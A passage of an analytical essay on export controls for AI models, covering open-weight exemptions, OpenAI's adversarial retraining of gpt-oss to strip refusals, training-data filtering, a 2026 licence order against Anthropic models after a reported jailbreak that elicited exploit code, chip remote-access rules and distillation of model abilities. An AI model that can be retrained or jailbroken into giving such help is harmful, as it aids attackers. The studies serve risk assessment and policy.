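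Officials also accept that controlling what anyone can download is futile, because a licence requirement would inconvenience honest exporters and stop nobody else. That explains why the law ignores copies of something already public, but it is no reason to allow the first publication, which a law can treat as an export. Under the old encryption rules, according to the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), posting encryption software on the internet was an export unless the person took steps to keep foreigners from reaching it.

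### Published encryption code

In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, President Clinton (1996) determined that exporting encryption products could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and that courts couldn't review their foreign availability without exposing secrets. He also told officials not to treat encryption software as "technology", because they had to control it for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey.

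In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) relaxed its rules to accommodate open-source software. The change covered unrestricted source code whose authors did not demand a fee or royalty on products made with it. The current regulation, BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, drops that condition. It still states that the United States controls encryption software for what it can do, but it places published source code outside the EAR.

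Publishers of encryption source code have to email BIS only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that nobody has published or adopted as a standard. (BIS's guidance, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, still mentions the email for all encryption source code, but the regulation is binding.) Rivest published the chaffing method in 1998, so somebody could probably post source code for it today without notifying BIS.

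Object code qualifies for the exemption only if the matching source code is public too. BIS also warns that including published code doesn't make a product exempt, because the product is a new item that officials must assess as a whole. The rules under 4E091 were more lenient for companies that fine-tuned a published model and kept the result closed.

If officials treated weights like encryption object code, few open-weight models would meet the source code condition for exemption. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and the program that trained it, and most open-weight developers don't publish all of that.

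### A textbook or a working machine?

The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other precisely. Nobody reads weights for that purpose. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, but developers explain their ideas in papers. The trial judge, whom the Sixth Circuit reversed, had called encryption software "especially functional rather than expressive", as Internet Library quotes the decision. That description fits weights better than it fitted Junger's programs.

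*Code as Speech*, an article on these cases, points out that source code can be copyrighted like a book and patented like a machine. It is unclear whether weights can be copyrighted, because a training run, not a person, sets their values.

Model weights are like a textbook in that anyone who has them can retrieve facts the model learned from texts, such as facts about virology. But a textbook's reader has to do the work it describes, while someone who runs a model can have it look for flaws in a program without knowing how to find them.

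The exception for firearm files, which BIS introduced in the rule *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), makes a potentially useful distinction between a file that a machine can use directly and a written description of a gun that a person has to interpret. Weights are like the gun file in this respect, because free software can load and run them. However, the firearm exception covers only one kind of product. An exception for all weights that are "ready to run" would also cover models that only sort photographs.

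No American court seems to have decided whether weights are speech. Even if one ruled that they are, the government could still restrict some of them. Under *Junger*, it would have to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural". Tests of a particular model would be better evidence of such harm than the amount of computing used to train it.

### What OpenAI found when it retrained its own model

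Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If they keep the weights, they can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once they publish the weights, they can do neither, and recipients can retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that there is then "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

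Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it investigated how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It assumed that the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported the study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, where they objected that developers usually assessed an open-weight model by how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

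The researchers took the attacker's role by making a version that no longer refused, and others with further training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI released none of them. The researchers compared them with the original, with other open-weight models, with human experts on the biology tests, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

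The retrained model almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it wouldn't answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts on questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3.

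Any gain from the extra cybersecurity training on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model could solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles with 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but the attempts would be conspicuous on somebody else's live system.

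OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion. The researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better attacker might have got further. But they didn't retrain the competing open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

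Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. But they warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added little. The floating limit in 4E091 had the same weakness, since it would have risen as developers published larger models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

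O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection of documents. For the others, they first filtered out documents that seemed to concern hazardous biology, which removed 8 to 9% of the collection in the strictest version. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing.

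The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. Simply choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model assessed each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

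The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material. Even retraining on harmless encyclopaedia articles undid one of those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

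The filtered models still answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Combining the filter with another safeguard helped, but no combination protected against both retraining and supplied passages. The weakness to supplied passages may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right passage can also read it.

These were small models, far weaker than the best of their time, and the researchers tested their knowledge of biology only with multiple-choice questions. They conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much. The retraining took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably do more. The researchers thought good data would be harder to get than computing power. The test they used and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise.

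OpenAI's experience also suggests that partial cuts to training data don't work. The company filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. The model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

### A refused ability and a removed one

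| | The model refuses | The model never learned |
|---|---|---|
| As released | gives no help | gives little help |
| After retraining | the ability returns almost at once | the ability returns slowly, if the attacker has good data |
| With the missing information supplied | no information is missing | the model can use it |
| Nearest case in encryption law | encryption that anyone can switch on | Kerberos Bones |

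Under 5A002, the encryption entry, encryption counts as present if someone can switch it on without the manufacturer's secure activation. By the same reasoning, an official should count an ability that gpt-oss has but refuses to use, because a recipient can remove the refusal. The filtered models are closer to Bones, whose missing cipher Eric Young had to supply himself.

If the law covers only a model's capabilities as released, an official has to treat these two cases alike. For gpt-oss, that would mean accepting a score of zero that a skilled recipient could raise above the experts' baseline. If the law covers what a model could become, it needs to specify how much effort to assume, since enough retraining amounts to building a new model. Executive Order 14110 did not define this amount. A drafter could specify a budget, a skill level and access to certain data, as Wallace and colleagues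 did for their imaginary attacker.

The computation used for retraining is a poor guide to how much a dangerous ability has changed. The biology retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and therefore about the same share of the computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only after using about a third of the original computation, which is about 600 times as much.

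Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Dangerous facts about virology appear in a small share of documents, and a model can do most jobs without them. Hacking depends much more on general skill with computers, which developers and customers want a model to have.

### How far behind are published models?

The two studies tested models from 2025, and published models have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

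Other measures suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that the lag is almost twice what public tests show, which would make the four-month lag nearly eight months.

The American government's evaluators, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached similar figures. According to the National Law Review, they judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July they found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about six months old, and said GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models on a major coding leaderboard,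 though a single leaderboard is weaker evidence of general ability than the evaluators' tests. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

If the lag stays between four and eight months, a control on closed weights keeps an ability from foreign users for less than a year. The delay could still be worthwhile if people use it, for example, to fix the software flaws that the newest models can find. But OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss give little reassurance about newer models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Somebody would have to retrain one of them and test the result.

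### Why a national rule doesn't reach them

DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies. Once those companies had published the weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights would not have covered them. Without the exclusion for published weights, American officials would still have had to enforce the rule against companies in China that were free to publish under Chinese law.

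US authorities could order American websites to remove published weights, or forbid American companies to use them. Neither order would affect copies elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement wouldn't help much either, because China is not a member.

A rule that applied only to American developers would also send their foreign customers to competitors. The National Law Review reports that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have built national models on Qwen. If American companies stopped publishing weights, developers in those countries could use Qwen instead.

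### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers too if they put a general-purpose model on the European market. It exempts open-source models from only some duties. Their developers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

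To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or restrict companies with many users. Some models that people call "open" therefore don't qualify.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which usually means those trained with more than the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of these models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights, so the European exemption is much narrower than the American one.

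Some of the duties are hard to apply after publication, however. A developer gains nothing by protecting weights from theft when anyone can download them. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. The duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks is therefore most useful before release. These duties may never apply to a model below the limit that later becomes dangerous through retraining, unless the Commission designates it.

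### The case for the exemption and the case against

Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and several colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that open models spread power more widely, encourage innovation and let outsiders examine how a model works. They also said that regulators should consider how much risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and search engines, and that the evidence of added risk was limited. BIS took a similar view when it wrote 4E091.

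*Deep Ignorance* shows how open models help research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could attack them and study what the filter had changed. A researcher who can only send questions to a closed model can't do most of this work.

In a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues argued instead that some highly capable models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They thought developers could achieve many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers deeper access. Wallace and colleagues supported publishing gpt-oss but expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level. They said developers would then need new safeguards and society better defences.

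Giving only selected people access to a model is a reasonable substitute for publishing its weights for some research, but it lets the developer choose its own critics. It also doesn't help a company that wants to run a model without depending on the developer. Bommasani and his colleagues have the better argument when a model adds little to what is already public, as most open-weight releases probably do.

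The argument that controlling published weights is futile is much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. Before that model is published, controls could still work because nobody outside the company has a copy, and a mistaken release would be permanent. The American exemption nevertheless treats its weights like those of any other published model.

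## Is giving access to a capability an export?

A developer can let people all over the world use a model without transferring its weights. A customer in Toronto types a request, a data centre in Virginia runs the model, and only the request and the answer cross the border. The owner of a chip can similarly rent it out over the internet. Export law deals with items that move from one country or person to another, and in 2026 the American government applied it to both kinds of access.

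### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

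Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

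Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). It got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) warns that this report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

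Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but according to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who had seen the original work also denied that it was a jailbreak and called it defensive research.

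In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

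Reports differ on what happened to Mythos 5 after that. MeriTalk wrote that the decision restored global access to both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that both were available again to "their respective users". That is more accurate, because Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. By 30 June the company had restored it only to some American organisations and was still talking to officials about its other partners at home and abroad. An update the next day announced that access to both models was restored, without specifying for whom. So the licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained a restricted product, and some foreign partners may have waited longer for it.

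### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented. The firm's full analysis, which Mondaq republished, identifies two legal grounds.

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows the government to issue is-informed letters where exports pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some basis in fact, given reports of the models' hacking skills. But nobody had used the section to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. The government could answer that a company which can't tell a Canadian customer from a Russian officer creates the same risk everywhere. That fairly describes Anthropic's situation on 12 June, but the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost anything sold online.

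The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The Act provides for several departments to identify these technologies together. On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to confirm which powers it had used and whether it had followed the interagency procedure (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. His answer is plausible for section 744.22(b), which works through letters to individual companies, but harder to reconcile with section 4817.

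### What was the item, and did it move?

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting or transferring an item. There are at least three things the item could have been.

The exported item could have been the weights. Unpublished weights are probably technology under the EAR, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the files receives them, so the letter was well supported for some of the company's staff. Customers never receive the weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States, and that customers abroad get access to a capability without possessing the technology.

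The export could have been Fable 5's answers, which do cross borders. An answer can contain controlled technology, and sending it abroad may then need a licence, whether a person or a model wrote it. But most of the answers were about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans. Even the exploit code that alarmed officials was probably not controlled, because the cybersecurity entries exclude intrusion software itself. A control on answers would therefore have covered far less than the letter did.

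The remaining candidate is the model's ability to respond, and it is the only one that fits what the letter restricted. Mayer Brown says that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use something, and Lutnick didn't identify anything that Fable 5 was required for. The definition has mentioned "models" since at least 1996, but the drafters can't have had this kind of model in mind then.

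Even if a model is an item, answering a prompt may not transfer it. Commerce's position resembles the deemed-export rule, but that rule depends on a foreign person learning the technology. An engineer who uses a secret formula to design a wing for a foreign client exports the design but not the formula. Somebody who asks Fable 5 to fix a program learns about the program and almost nothing about the model's weights. BIS had taken this view of software that people use over the internet. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies had relied on them, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived.

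The government's case is stronger on the aim of the law than on its wording. A foreign intelligence service that can send Fable 5 unlimited requests gets much of what it would get by stealing the weights, although Anthropic can monitor and cut off its access. American law already has a rule that suits this situation better. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what Americans may do to support military intelligence in certain countries, and "support" includes performing a service, so nobody has to decide whether an item moved. But the rule covers only particular users, so it wouldn't have justified cutting off a customer in Canada.

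One such customer, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. It argued, among other things, that the letter went beyond the powers Congress had granted. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger can only make arguments of this kind or constitutional ones. The court may also have had little left to decide after the controls were withdrawn, which is how Bernstein's case over encryption source code ended.

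### A name on the letter, a capability behind it

On paper the June letter was an artefact rule, because it named two products. Officials chose those products for what they could do, but the order did not describe that ability, which would have been difficult to define. If Lutnick had required a licence for any model that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, the rule would also have covered GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and several others, by Anthropic's account. Because the letter named products instead, Anthropic knew exactly what to switch off and its competitors had no new duties.

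The sentence Bloomberg quotes refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" without a version number, so it could also cover an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic treated the order as covering only the two new releases. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the term "Covered Models".

The way the controls ended also makes it doubtful that officials were worried about the model itself. Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, came back first because Commerce knew who would receive it. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate program between the customer and the model. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic didn't report any change to the underlying model, so the changes by 30 June were to the service around it and the company's promises.

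Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control that the government might have been applying. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, a test Anthropic thought Fable 5 passed. Under the second, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. The second theory is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it would cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer thinks a government might reasonably prefer it, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. That argument is weaker for a hosted model than for published weights, since the developer can switch the service off in an evening, as Anthropic did.

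The government got a similar result from OpenAI without sending a letter. At the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer new models to the government before releasing them. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers responded to the Anthropic episode by calling the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

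### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS had given companies similar advice about computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its advice that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR because the supplier "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company could often rent H100s from a data centre in Malaysia, but it couldn't freely buy them, even through a subsidiary abroad. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* describes guidance from May 2026 that repeated this limit on buying.

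BIS had already tried to discourage some of these arrangements. Its May 2025 policy statement, summarised by Mondaq, treated training AI models for companies headquartered in China as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. This left data centres to judge whether a particular customer was a problem.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access that also repealed the entry for model weights. It was scheduled to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review, the new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American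 arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

This rule is more plausibly about exports than the June letter is, because the chip is an item that someone ships. Under the rule, remote access is the chip's end use, as a nuclear plant might be the end use of a pump.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Norway starts renting its H100s to a Chinese company on a large enough scale, BIS counts the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved. The EAR provide some basis for this, because they define such a transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The Norwegian operator needs permission even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with an American company.

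### Counting to 12 million

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips in a group. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (The 16-bit rating gives 15,824, and the difference is only rounding.) The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA cites a press estimate of about 750. WilmerHale calls the threshold low and notes that the Biden administration's rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence if the shipment was a low-volume order.

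For training, 758 H100s provide a substantial amount of computing, though far less than the largest developers use. At 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They could match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months and pass the European limit of 10^25 operations in a little over a year. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

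But the threshold measures capacity, not how long the customer has it. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 7,500 for a month is ten times over it, despite getting less computing in total. Chips too slow for entry 3A090, such as the H20, apparently don't count towards the sum.

An obvious way to stay below the threshold is to divide the chips between buildings, so BIS also counts "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The table applies section 744.24 to some invented arrangements. It assumes that all the foreign data centres are large ones in Norway, where companies from the listed countries use well under half of the computing. (BIS says an older rule already applies if one of these companies is the main remote user.)

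| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed under 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for a Chinese company | 11.1 million | no |
| 800 H100s for a Chinese company | 12.7 million | yes |
| 400 at each of two sites that share work between them | 12.7 million | yes |
| 400 from each of two unconnected operators | 6.3 million each | probably not |
| 2,000 for a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one | 31.7 million | yes |
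| 2,000 for a Chinese retailer, used only to rank products | 31.7 million | no, if the exporter reports it |
| 2,000 in Texas for a Chinese company | 31.7 million | probably not |

A customer of two unconnected operators might use its own software to divide its work between them. It isn't obvious whether that would make the data centres "linked", since the operators would share nothing with each other. This is the cluster problem from the 1990s on a larger scale. As before, the distance between the chips is a drawback for training one large model, but it matters much less for running a finished one.

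Law firms also describe the count differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive at a data centre, which suggests adding all of them together. Katten advises operators to track computing for each customer group. An operator giving ten unrelated Chinese start-ups access to 80 H100s each would need a licence if their computing is added together, but not if each customer group is counted separately.

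BIS wrote section 744.24 to apply when a chip goes abroad or its use changes there, so it does not cover the chips in the Texas case, which never leave the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a control on operators of data centres outside the country. Other rules might still apply, for example if the customer worked for military intelligence.

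### Checking the customers

An exporter can't see who logs in to a data centre in another country, so BIS expects it to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator won't or can't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew of a forbidden use. This removes much of the advantage of not asking. Unlike Tansy's seller in the earlier invented example, who could escape a purpose rule by believing the wholesaler's story, a chip exporter under section 744.24 has to show why it believed what it was told.

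The checks have to go further than the direct customer. According to Katten, the rule covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in the training, or provides models to that company. So although BIS repealed its control on weights, it kept a condition on chips that limits who may receive some of the models trained on them. A data centre operator would find this hard to check, because a Singaporean customer, for example, may start a training run without knowing who will buy the finished model.

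The rule also adds a simpler control. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This is an ordinary list-and-destination control that a customs officer can apply to a physical shipment. BIS presumably added it because it doubts that customer checks in those countries will be enough.

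### The exemption for recommender systems

A company from a listed country can use any number of chips for a "commercial recommender system", which an online shop or social network uses to choose what to show people. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending goods, services or content that businesses offer. A system designed or used to generate new text, pictures or software doesn't qualify.

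This puts a test of function and purpose inside a numerical rule. The number alone would have caught the retailer in the table, whose 2,000 H100s only sort shoes, a use BIS evidently didn't mind. But the retailer could switch the same chips to training a language model, and the building's electricity meter would show little difference. The exemption also works badly for products that both sort and generate content. If the retailer's system starts writing a short description under each pair of shoes, it generates new text and loses the exemption, though it has become no more useful to an army.

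Katten found that the exemption conflicts with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The regulation should prevail over the introduction, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Did BIS need a new law?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate remote access to controlled items, and Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's powers. The bill has not become law. Mayer Brown made the same point about the June letter, arguing that nobody would propose such a bill if BIS already had the authority.

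This argument has some force against BIS, which changed its advice although the statute had not changed. It is weaker as evidence of what the 2018 Act means, since legislators also propose bills to settle doubts, and courts usually give little weight to a bill that hasn't passed. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", which is reasonable for new shipments, because an exporter who sends chips abroad for a forbidden use has long needed a licence.

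The doubts are greater for the operator in Norway whose chips arrived years ago. WilmerHale notes that existing data centres with "significant" business of this kind must get a licence within 90 days, but that BIS does not define "significant" in the rule or say which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS relies more on the power that the bill would have given it as it comes closer to regulating the rental itself.

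### Abilities copied through a model's answers

Access to a model comes closest to a transfer of it when a user distils the model, which means training a student model on its answers. A single answer reveals very little about the original model, but someone who trains a student on several million answers can keep what the student learned after the developer closes their account.

The answers used to train a student model needn't cost much. At launch, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost about $500,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. A training run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. Nobody outside the companies concerned knows how much of Fable 5's ability a student model could gain from ten million answers, but it would certainly be less than all of it. The student model's owner would also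 have to pay for its training.

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had previously identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models "in authoritarian countries". The announcement included no company names or figures, so readers couldn't judge how far the attempts had succeeded. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, because a model distilled from Claude competes with Anthropic's own models wherever it is built. Anthropic added a classifier to detect requests that look like part of a distillation campaign. These requests go to Opus 4.8, so that a model trained on the responses learns from a weaker model.

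Export law has barely covered distillation since the repeal of the entry for model weights, which counted the teacher model's training compute towards the student's total. The student's owner receives only text and makes the new weights itself, possibly on its own chips in its own country. If it rents more than about 758 H100s abroad for the training, section 744.24 may apply to the data centre. But distillation reduces the computing a student needs, so it is easier to stay below that number.

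Developers can fall back on private law, but none of it fits well. Their terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A developer can close an account for a breach, but winning damages from a company in China is harder. A copyright claim is doubtful because American courts require a human author. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret, so a company that opened accounts under false names would be in a weaker position than one that paid for access under its own name. The developer would still have to show that answers it sells to the public contain a secret.

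A licence requirement for foreign users, like the one in the June letter, would make distillation from abroad unlawful if the courts accepted that access is an export. It would work poorly in practice, because a distiller who already uses false names could also claim to be American and rent an address in Delaware. Honest customers in Canada would lose the service or have to prove who they were. A limit on the number of answers per customer would restrict banks and software companies that need millions of answers for their own work, and a distiller could stay below it by opening more accounts.

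## Could a rule turn on tested capabilities?

A regulator who tested a distilled model directly would not need to know which teacher it had learned from or whose chips its owner had rented. If the model could break into a bank's computers, the law would cover it, however it got that ability. This is a function rule like the one for Tansy, and it is similarly vague until somebody specifies which computers the model must break into, with what help and in how many attempts.

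### Six things to specify

Suppose a government wants to require a licence for models that are good at hacking. Its drafter could cover any model that completes at least 60 of the 100 tasks in the 2027 edition of an official intrusion test, when the national laboratory runs the test with the model's safeguards off and allows ten attempts at each task. This invented rule specifies six things:

- an ability (breaking into computers);
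- a test (the 100 tasks);
- a pass mark (60);
- the conditions (safeguards off, ten attempts);
- a tester (the national laboratory);
- a date (the 2027 edition, since the next one may be harder).

If the drafter leaves one of these out, somebody has to settle it later, when they already know which model it will affect. If the rule doesn't set the test conditions, one tester could allow a single attempt per task and report a score of 40, while another could allow a hundred attempts and report 75 for the same model. The definition of intrusion software named an ability but no test, and researchers and officials had to argue about what it covered.

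Even a complete threshold gives developers less warning than a compute limit does, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What the AI Act specifies

The EU's AI Act already has a capability test of a sort. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluations must use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't name any benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) or set a pass mark. The only number in it is the compute limit, so classification depends mostly on that.

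The European Commission can also designate a model below that limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, such as the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its autonomy.

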